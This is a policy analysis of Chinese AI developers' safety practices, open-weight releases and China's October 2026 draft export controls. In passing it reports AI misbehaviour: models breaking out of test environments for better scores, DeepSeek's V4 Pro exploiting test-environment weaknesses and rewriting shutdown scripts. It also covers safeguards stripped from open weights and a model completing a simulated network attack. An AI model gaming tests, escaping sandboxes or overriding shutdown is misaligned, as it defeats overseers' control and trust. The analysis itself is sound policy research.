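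The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may account for the gap. If Moonshot relied on distillation, K3 would have learned least about subjects on which American models refuse to help, such as hacking. American safeguards would then limit Chinese models too, at least until Chinese developers train for hacking themselves.

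The testers published their findings, including the failure of K3's safeguards, on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot still released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A Chinese developer could object that the American government has an interest in making Chinese models look both backward and unsafe, but CAISI's main finding matches CAICT's, and the two testers work for rival governments. The comparison of safeguards is also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that the public gets, but ran GLM-5.2 without any that Zhipu might add on its own service, and it acknowledged that tests through Zhipu's API could give different results. Concordia AI's results for DeepSeek show that such filters can make a large difference. CAISI's setup is still the relevant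 one for an open-weight model, since an attacker would also download the weights and run them without those filters.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In the months after these assessments, two companies changed how they handle hacking ability. Zhipu trained its next model to be better at hacking and then delayed releasing the weights. Moonshot tried to keep the ability out of its next model.

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

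Zhipu was partly responsible for the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the result an "emergent" ability that developed faster than the company had expected. Both accounts can be true, since a company can train a model in a skill and still be surprised by how quickly it learns, but "emergent" is an odd word for an ability the model had practised.

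Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder test of exploiting flaws, it came third among the models Zhipu tried, behind those two. The company also listed 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. It admitted that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

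Two weeks of early access lets defenders find and repair some flaws before attackers get the same tool. The extra safeguards make casual misuse harder, but a skilled attacker can remove them from a downloaded model. Zhipu set the delay at two weeks from the beginning, but it would protect more people if its length depended on how many serious flaws had been repaired.

No binding rule required the delay. Zhipu's AIIA and Seoul pledges fit what it did, but they don't explain the timing. The same pledges were in force in June, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 without publishing any results on hacking or safeguards. By August, CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.2, some American companies were slowing releases for security reasons, and the American government appeared to be considering rules for open models.

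Commercial interest best explains Zhipu's short delay. Zhipu has sold shares in Hong Kong since January and plans a second listing in Shanghai. The delay did the company little harm, and it advertised the model's capability and introduced the model to security firms. It also let Zhipu present a hacking tool as protection for other people's software. That argument has some merit, since Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models' guardrails had blocked its requests.

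When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed material about hacking from the training data and from the environments where the model practises tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

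Filtering doubled the share of the available score that the model missed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. This protection should last longer than a trained refusal, because removing a refusal restores access to the ability behind it, while someone who downloads K3.1 Pro would have to teach it the missing skills. But the filtered model did better on the test than its predecessor. If that predecessor is Kimi K3 or a later version of it, Moonshot has published weights that are probably better at hacking than the model that completed the simulated network attack in July.

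Like DeepSeek's tiers, Moonshot's limit changes depending on what competitors release. The two test scores show that Moonshot tested a more dangerous version of its model. It has not said what happened to that version.

A pledge probably doesn't explain Moonshot's decision, since the company wasn't among the first to sign the AIIA commitments and didn't sign the Seoul ones. TC260 had advised keeping sensitive data out of training sets, but its advice covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, not hacking. China had published draft export controls on some hacking-related AI the week before. Filtering data and training a model on it takes longer than a week, so the draft can't have prompted the decision, though Moonshot may have known that controls were coming.

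Moonshot's reasons were probably broadly commercial. Most customers want a model that writes ordinary code and lose little if it is worse at breaking into computers. An attack traced to Kimi could lead governments in China or abroad to restrict open models, on which Moonshot's reputation depends. The doctrine is also most likely to have helped here, because a manager arguing for the filter could present it as protecting both national security and the company's growth.

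### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking in agents. Developers train an agent by rewarding it for success, which an automatic check usually measures. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might be rewarded when the program passes a set of tests. The agent can either repair the program or alter the tests so that the broken program passes. If both earn the reward, training will strengthen whichever habit is easier.

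By October 2026, DeepSeek had disclosed enough about its countermeasures against models gaming tests for Concordia AI to cover them in its newsletter. In November, Concordia AI reported that V4 Pro showed some tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. The testers found few exact shortcuts but thought the tendency deserved continued attention. If DeepSeek used the countermeasures on V4 Pro, they did not eliminate the tendency, and without a measurement from before they were introduced, it is impossible to say how much they helped.

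Commercial interest explains this work well, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that cheats, and no filing test covers reward hacking. The work also matters for loss of control, since the models in TC260's list of incidents broke out of their test environments to get better scores. Development and security don't conflict here, because the company protects the public by improving its product. The doctrine would favour such work, but DeepSeek would have had reason to do it anyway.

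ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is harder to assess. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Seed, which develops ByteDance's models. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team ByteDance set up in 2023, and its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data.

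ByteDance's department nominally fulfils the AIIA promise to appoint a leader and a specialist team for safety. But none of its reported tasks involves testing for dangerous abilities or deciding whether to release a model. Content rules that apply to training material and the need for better data explain such a team better than concern about severe risks does. This assessment would change if ByteDance gave the department the power to delay a launch, but the company has not announced any such power.

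Alibaba described its methods in more detail in an April 2025 report published with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba trains its models on examples suited to Chinese regulations and attacks them before release with two tools of its own: Moyu, which imitates real use of a product, and RedChain, which automatically generates attacks in several languages and over several rounds of conversation. The system can answer common questions with responses approved in advance. If there is no approved response, it screens both the question and the model's reply.

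Alibaba's approach closely follows the rules on generative AI. Its approved answers, screening and training examples all help a chatbot pass filing and comply with the rules afterwards. The report also suggests that open-source AI may need stricter licences than ordinary software, depending on what a model can do. But AI Safety in China found no discussion of catastrophic risks in the report. Alibaba could use the same attack tools to test whether a model helps with pathogens if it added the questions and hired people who could judge the answers.

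Binding rules have had a more visible effect on both companies. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline while it worked out how to comply with new rules on human-like AI services. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that ByteDance then did the same with its chatbot, Doubao. Two of China's largest AI companies therefore withdrew working features over rules aimed mainly at emotional companions. By comparison, the longest publicly announced delay over a severe risk in these cases was two weeks, by Zhipu.

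### Tests that companies may not have published

Some firms may run dangerous-capability tests and keep the results private, so this evidence may understate what they do. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases, according to China Economic Review, but its count covers only published results and can't rule out private testing.

Private testing would also fit the way China supervises frontier AI. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A company that follows this approach would tell officials about a dangerous result and might see no reason to tell anyone else.

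The companies' own publications contain some evidence of unpublished tests. Zhipu released no hacking results with GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later, it reported in GLM-5.3's model card that the new model had more than doubled GLM-5.2's performance at exploiting flaws, so it must have tested the older model too, though perhaps only after release. Moonshot has an internal hacking test and mentioned scores from it when announcing a safety measure. The commissioned results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out in late November, but the version tested was dated August.

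All of these examples involve hacking except DeepSeek's, which Concordia AI carried out. Hacking tests also measure a skill that developers want to advertise, so a company may run them without thinking about safety. Evidence that a company privately tests whether its models help with pathogens or resist shutdown would reveal more about its concern with severe risks. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but the institute's reviewers still complained that companies' disclosures neglected key kinds of risk.

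Dated records would show whether a company tested a particular model for dangers before releasing it. The company could show an outside evaluator its pre-launch test plan, raw logs and minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The evaluator could then publish the dates and the dangers covered without revealing anything useful to an attacker. CAICT could publish similar information, since it has asked signatories of the AIIA pledge which datasets they use. Contracts with biologists or former employees' accounts would be weaker evidence, but better than a general assurance that a model is safe.

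Outsiders can also learn from changes to a product. If a company removes particular biological data from a model, or offers a feature only to vetted laboratories, it has probably found something that worried it. If a company tests in secret and never changes a model or a launch date, outsiders have nothing to observe, and the tests may not be protecting anyone.

Companies have reasons for secrecy besides the fear of damaging market confidence. A detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens could guide an attacker. A record showing that managers knew of a danger and released the model anyway could also help a victim's case, because liability depends on fault. A cautious lawyer therefore has reason to advise against publishing a test, and perhaps against running it.

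For now, there is reasonably good evidence that Zhipu and Moonshot privately test their models for hacking risks, but only weak evidence that most Chinese developers privately test for biological risks or loss of control. If a model has not been independently tested, outsiders should not assume that its developer has checked for either of the latter two.

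## Open-weight release and export controls

The doctrine's aims of development and security conflict most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Others can then copy the model freely, which spreads Chinese technology around the world but also gives the model's dangerous abilities to people whom neither the company nor the state can supervise.

### What China gains and what it risks

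Adoption abroad is the most visible gain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) suggests that China may also gain goodwill, as people who build on its technology may think better of the country and take other business to its cloud companies.

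Open weights also help Chinese companies cope with the shortage of chips, because users who download a model run it on their own chips rather than the company's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because once they have a model's weights they can adapt their hardware to it and so make customers less dependent on Nvidia's software.

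Some of these gains count as security under the doctrine. Government offices, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its users would still depend on the company that runs it.

The main drawback of open-weight release is that nobody can recall published weights. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them. Users can also remove the safeguards. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of doing so for Zhipu's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Their joint report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public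 reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such tools can also reach a model through its developer's API, so the case is only partial evidence about open weights.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changed little, because most people lacked the hardware to threaten China's security with such a model, and the United States had both the hardware and stronger models. But using a model to rob a bank takes far less computing power than using one to threaten a country, and the bank may be outside China. The doctrine is about China's own security, so harm to foreigners matters under it mainly if it damages China's reputation or trade.

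### Why Webster thinks the balance is unsettled

Webster, who edits DigiChina, thinks some commentators read too much into one line of Xi's July speech when they concluded that China had chosen openness regardless of the risks. The phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have foreseen today's language models, and Xi turned next to the need for control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. It could at any time stop companies from publishing weights, so officials evidently did not find the risks of earlier releases unacceptable. That inference is fair for Kimi K3, because the British and American test results were public before Moonshot released the weights.

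Observers often expect fear of political dissent to make the Party restrict open models. Webster considers this an unlikely trigger for several reasons:

- Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI had helped to write it.
- Developers train some political discipline into the weights before release.
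- The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.
- If discontent were strong enough to overwhelm the police, it would threaten the Party even without AI.

The point about surveillance is the most convincing. A small model can write leaflets, so dissidents would not need one that costs millions to run. Users can also train away much of a model's political censorship, but dissidents would still have to distribute what they wrote.

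Webster considers cyberattacks a more likely trigger. An open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could help criminals or hostile states attack important Chinese systems. If a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad, China might be blamed as it was over Covid. But Webster doesn't expect officials to act on a model's test scores alone. China's networks were already vulnerable to the American government, and an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. Officials would have to believe that some group had all three and lacked only a better model.

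The risk of biological or chemical weapons could also lead Beijing to restrict open-weight releases, particularly if someone demonstrated that a model had helped to make such a weapon. Even then, officials could continue to allow releases but require developers to filter dangerous material out of training data. They may also think they have time, because American companies are likely to encounter new dangers first. If Chinese models are six months behind, Beijing can watch what goes wrong in the United States and, if necessary, block its own companies' next releases.

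Other analysts expected a tougher response. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), a reporter for the South China Morning Post, that China might find open models too dangerous to release as their capabilities approached those of Mythos. A partial test came in September, within weeks of Webster's article. According to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. China let Zhipu publish the weights anyway, which supports Webster's view that capability alone would not be enough to prompt a tougher response. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the American standards agency also called the model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

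### From consultations to a draft

Chinese officials had been discussing limits since before the summer. On 12 June the American government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering controls of its own. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, describes the Chinese plan as mirroring the American move and as a sign of growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks.

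The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. The discussions covered licences for open and closed models, according to the risk consultancy RANE's summary of the Reuters report. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting funding for AI startups and making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. The consultations were continuing two weeks later, when Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that regulators were asking the same three companies how to limit transfers abroad. People in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

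Fear of losing technology may have prompted the consultations as much as fear of misuse did. Making it an offence to leak a model protects its owner's secrets, and would be irrelevant to a company that had already published the weights.

Legal scholars had meanwhile been developing "tiered governance" (分级管理), under which the state would regulate more sensitive models more strictly. In May, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Companies would file a registration for ordinary open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face real export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

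Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone learn how to make parts of biological or chemical weapons, or whose weights could be used to find flaws in computer systems. The second criterion would probably rule out every leading Chinese model, since being good at coding includes finding flaws. Zhipu's models alone have found more than 2,000 flaws.

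By late July, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining tiered governance to the public. Cheung and Wang saw this as a sign that the idea was gaining official support.

### What the October draft covers

On 16 October, in Announcement No. 48 (2026), the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries rely on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's technology import and export regulations, which give a final catalogue a much firmer legal basis than a TC260 framework or an industry pledge.

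Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. But part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the Commerce Ministry. This applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership or control.

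The AI proposals go well beyond hacking. The table groups the main ones and adds an interpretation of what each control chiefly protects.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | What the control chiefly protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban | Possible victims of attacks, including the Chinese state |
| AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities | Restriction | Possible victims, and China's own advantage |
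| Models trained on China's "core" data | Ban | Chinese data |
| Models trained on China's "important" data | Restriction | Chinese data |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | State systems |
| Models above a threshold of size or ability | Restriction | China's technological position |
| AI chip design and fast connections for computing clusters | Restriction | Chinese industry |

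A company cannot export a banned technology, but it can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. According to the South Reviews (南风窗) article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a model is restricted if it meets any of three criteria: at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or ability that ranks among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

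An agent technology can qualify for restriction with a single skill, such as coordinating 60 or more agents at once with high consistency or accurately handling at least 200 outside tools. Like the model thresholds, these criteria are based on how well a system performs, regardless of whether it could help an attacker.

### Why open release can continue

None of this necessarily stops companies from publishing weights, because the announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. South Reviews therefore concludes that V4 Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max will face no real restriction, but that ERNIE 5.0 will because it is a closed model.

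Companies would receive automatic licences for new releases. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that these would allow export practically as soon as a company reports it. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) lists the exemption for past releases and the automatic licence for future ones directly after the two-trillion limit. The ministry also said that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as exporting it, but giving foreigners access through an API, a website or an app would not.

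Events in the following week supported this reading. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. The interim procedure only requires companies to register, though some English-language reports described the registrations as approval. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people outside China were using DeepSeek's models long before then.

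The automatic licence may not protect a model that is very good at hacking, because licences apply only to restricted technology and not to banned technology. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers make clear whether a general-purpose model that can write malicious code counts as "malicious code generation technology", which is banned. The ban could cover the best coding models, or it could cover only tools built for attack, in which case a company could still publish a general-purpose model that does the same job.

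Even if the state granted every licence, officials would learn about releases in advance and would have a legal procedure in place if they later decided to refuse one. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so. Chinese regulators have expanded modest procedures before, as when they extended the registry for recommendation algorithms to chatbots.

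The October draft is more lenient on frontier models than Chen's proposal. Chen wanted them to pass a security assessment before publication, whereas the ministries propose to license their open release automatically. The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the item, the recipient, the intended use and the price. Those details suit a sale to a known customer, but a regulator worried about a free download would ask how the model had performed in tests of hacking or biology.

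### Which kind of security the draft serves

China can use export controls to keep valuable technology in the country or to keep dangerous technology from people who would misuse it. One rule may do both, but officials would treat open weights very differently depending on which purpose they had in mind. Officials trying to prevent misuse would worry most about publication, because it lets anyone obtain the model. They might worry more about a foreign company quietly buying a startup and moving its engineers abroad if their aim were to protect Chinese technology.

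The ministry justified the AI proposals mainly on safety grounds. It said that self-directed malware tools could be used to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that they could endanger both China and other countries if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. It presented the new rules as a way to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Foreign governments could share these concerns, and a ban on exporting such tools could do some good outside China.

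Much of the remaining text fits the protection of technology better. The clearest example is the top-ten criterion, which depends on how a model compares with its competitors. A model that could help attack a power grid could fall below this threshold once ten better ones had appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they were no longer advanced. That makes sense for trade secrets, which lose value with age, but old malware can still work on computers that nobody has updated.

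Chinese commentary on the draft emphasises the same purpose. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said the catalogue would help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher quoted in the same article, stressed preventing technology from spreading and harming international peace. South Reviews described a new stage of Chinese AI policy that puts "technology sovereignty" first.

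South Reviews traces that stage partly to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion, and Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. They prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. The October draft requires registration when a technology's owner comes under foreign control, as Manus would have if Meta had bought it.

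The timing fits more than one explanation. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, so Kimi K3, released in July, can't have prompted it. Mythos and the decision on Manus both date from April. Lawyers who took part in the discussions said officials had revised the technical details since the first version to keep up with the industry and accepted many of the companies' suggestions.

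The ministry's language makes the two purposes harder to separate. It said it wanted to control AI, biomedicine and solar technology together to prevent technology from getting out of control (失控) and spreading improperly. Solar cells cannot act on their own, so 失控 must refer at least partly to China losing control over who has its technology, although the ministry said elsewhere that AI itself should remain under human control.

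Foreign policy also affects who gets the technology. The ministry promised to ease exports for cooperation among WAICO members, but membership is weak evidence of whether a country can keep a model out of criminals' hands.

The draft mainly protects Chinese technology and data, though a smaller set of its controls could reduce harm. It would do little about the weights of general-purpose models, which are the easiest way for hacking ability to spread. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 was already available for download when the ministries proposed their controls on hacking tools. No export rule could have retrieved it, so the draft's exclusion of public technology is realistic, but it also gives companies that dislike export controls a reason to publish.

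The doctrine helped the ministry present all this as one policy. The ministry justified the AI controls first as a way to keep the technology safe and controllable, then as a way to encourage open source and cooperation. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quoted the ministry's assurance that "the vast majority will remain freely exportable". A government without the doctrine could have written similar rules, since the United States has also restricted AI exports for reasons that combine safety with competition.

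### A strategy of dependence or a way to find customers

The two House committees believe that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread so that other countries come to depend on them. In a seven-month investigation, they obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

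The committees base their case partly on Chinese texts. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a combination of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also point to state investment funds and subsidised computing, which help developers survive heavy losses. They think developers have now moved on to making money from foreign users, because new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

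Some Chinese scholarship also supports the idea of deliberate influence. Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries that accept open Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". The argument shows how one scholar would like open models to work, but not that companies release them for that reason.

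The companies themselves give commercial reasons for releasing their weights. Zhipu kept its main model closed in 2024 but reversed that policy after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, its product director, said that openness brings attention first and paying customers later, and that it was the only way into the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". Many foreign customers won't send their data to a Chinese company, but some will run a Chinese model on their own computers.

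Companies also differ in ways that a single state strategy would not predict. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then published the weights of the equivalent 3.8 model and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted API income. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can earn more from a closed model than a startup with few chips can. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that staff at other laboratories can also disagree about whether to release weights.

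Most careful accounts include both the state and the market. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) judged that government support had been substantial but was not the only reason Chinese open models succeeded, and that it might not continue. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) describes five factors that reinforce one another, including low training costs, national prestige, state support and a wish to undercut American companies' revenue.

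The committees are right that the state encourages open release and benefits from it. Their comparison with Huawei is weaker, because open weights give users more independence than most technology does. A Brazilian bank that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba and the Chinese government want the bank to stop. Chinese scholars value the same protection for their own banks. The Brazilian bank would depend on China only for later versions, and it could switch to another model, though the committees warn that switching can take months.

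Export licences could give Beijing more leverage from that dependence, because it could withhold the next version. This makes the committees' argument stronger than it was before October. But the threat would be weaker for as long as China keeps granting licences automatically.

American policy could also make open release less attractive. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. If Washington closed the American market to these models, Zhipu would lose one of its main commercial reasons for publishing weights. Beijing would still have diplomatic reasons for wanting them published, so whether Zhipu continued would be better evidence of whether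 the company or the state drives open release than anything either has written.

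## Which safety measures Chinese developers are likely to adopt

As long as Beijing lets companies publish their models' weights, most of the protection against a dangerous Chinese model has to come from what its developer does before release. The forecast here of which precautions developers will take is a rough inference from evidence on rules, standards and company behaviour. No Chinese body has announced these precautions as a plan.

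### Four questions about a measure

Four questions sort the possible measures fairly well:

- **Danger.** Does the measure answer a danger that the state already names?
- **Growth.** Does it leave development and adoption largely unhindered?
- **Checking.** Can a state-linked body check it?
- **Place.** Does an existing rule or standard give it a place?

The questions about danger and growth come from the doctrine. The other two reflect how Chinese regulation works, and would help predict what companies do in any heavily regulated industry. So if the forecast proves accurate, that will be only partly because of the doctrine.

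The effect on growth probably matters most. TC260 can write a missing standard and CAICT can learn to test for a new danger, but neither can keep a six-month delay from being expensive. Anyone choosing the test's questions in late 2026 already knows that Moonshot removed hacking data and Zhipu delayed releasing its weights, so only later decisions can confirm the test.

A measure counts as adopted in the table if at least four of the eight main developers apply it to their strongest models by the end of 2027 and there is public evidence that they do. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90 percent, "likely" 60 to 90, "uncertain" 35 to 60, "unlikely" 10 to 35, and "very unlikely" less than 10.

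| Measure | Danger | Growth | Checking | Place | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safeguards | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, binding | Already adopted |
| Agent permission limits and shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advisory, standards planned | Very likely |
| Testing for severe risks by state-linked bodies before release | Yes | Mostly, if quick | Yes | Voluntary tests only | Likely |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes for illegal content, advisory for the rest | Likely, to officials only |
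| Protection of unreleased model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advisory | Likely |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes, if short | Yes | Hardly any | Likely |
| Removal of biological and cyber knowledge | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Advisory for weapons | Likely for biology, uncertain for hacking |
| Published risk thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Advisory | Uncertain |
| Independent outside audit | Partly | Mostly | No | Hardly any | Unlikely |
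| Unilateral promise to halt training | Partly | No | With difficulty | No | Very unlikely |

Chinese developers are more likely to adopt limits on agents than any other new safety measure. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), published by an American think tank. Officials will struggle to reach those figures if businesses are afraid to give agents access to their accounts. A stop button and a list of permitted accounts also cost little to add. Making sure a model can't override the button is harder, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro has already rewritten shutdown scripts. Developers will probably install the button well before they can guarantee that it works.

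State-linked testing depends on who gets the authority to do it. In Asia Society's account of the July conference, Paul Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps China's most capable evaluator, because it trains large models itself. But it also competes with the companies it would test, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can require them to submit models before release. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, expects Beijing to keep exploring such testing, along with risk tiers and monitoring after release. She sees little incentive for a blanket ban on open models. New tests would probably be introduced through a standard. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC is in no hurry to write binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly framework. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, however.

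Chinese developers will probably report incidents to officials, who probably won't share the reports. TC260's 2025 guide on emergency response already tells companies how to classify and grade incidents, though AI Safety in China notes that the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. Companies have little reason to volunteer reports of near misses, such as an agent that escapes during an internal test and harms nobody, even though other developers would learn most from them.

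Chinese developers are likely to protect their model weights from theft. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists stolen weights among the risks to computing infrastructure, and companies already want to keep unreleased models from rivals. Protection matters most for versions a developer decides not to publish, such as the unfiltered model that Moonshot compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Staged release is easy to adopt because developers already commonly leave a gap between announcing a model and publishing it. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*. A company can run safety tests during such a gap without losing much. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting software flaws, according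 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An open-weight developer can't restrict access permanently without giving up openness, so Chinese developers are likely to restrict it only for weeks.

Companies have some official encouragement to set risk thresholds. CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe, AI Frontiers reports. CAICT recommends criteria for frontier risk, though the AIIA pledge calls only for baselines. Publishing thresholds is less attractive to companies, and DeepSeek and Zhipu seem most likely to do it. Tsinghua CISS notes that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie have recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasised safety evaluation.

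Independent audits are hard to arrange because a state-linked auditor is not independent of the government, and a foreign one would need access to weights and training records that officials may regard as protected technology. Commissioned tests, such as Concordia AI's work for DeepSeek, avoid this problem and will probably become more common, though testing through an API gives much less access than a full audit requires.

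### Removing dangerous training data

Suppose a company wants to train an open model with as little knowledge of biological weapons as possible. Biologists first help it describe what to remove, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily, and what to keep, such as ordinary virology. A smaller AI model then scans the training text and removes the documents that match the first description. The company also has to filter its practice tasks and any text written by other models, or they will reintroduce the knowledge. Finally, it tests the finished model on dangerous and ordinary biology, and asks specialists to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge in a copy.

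The state has named this danger repeatedly since TC260's first framework, which advised this kind of filtering. AI Safety in China reports that a later white paper was apparently the first central government policy document to highlight the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. A manager who proposes the filter can therefore cite official texts and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the risk is real.

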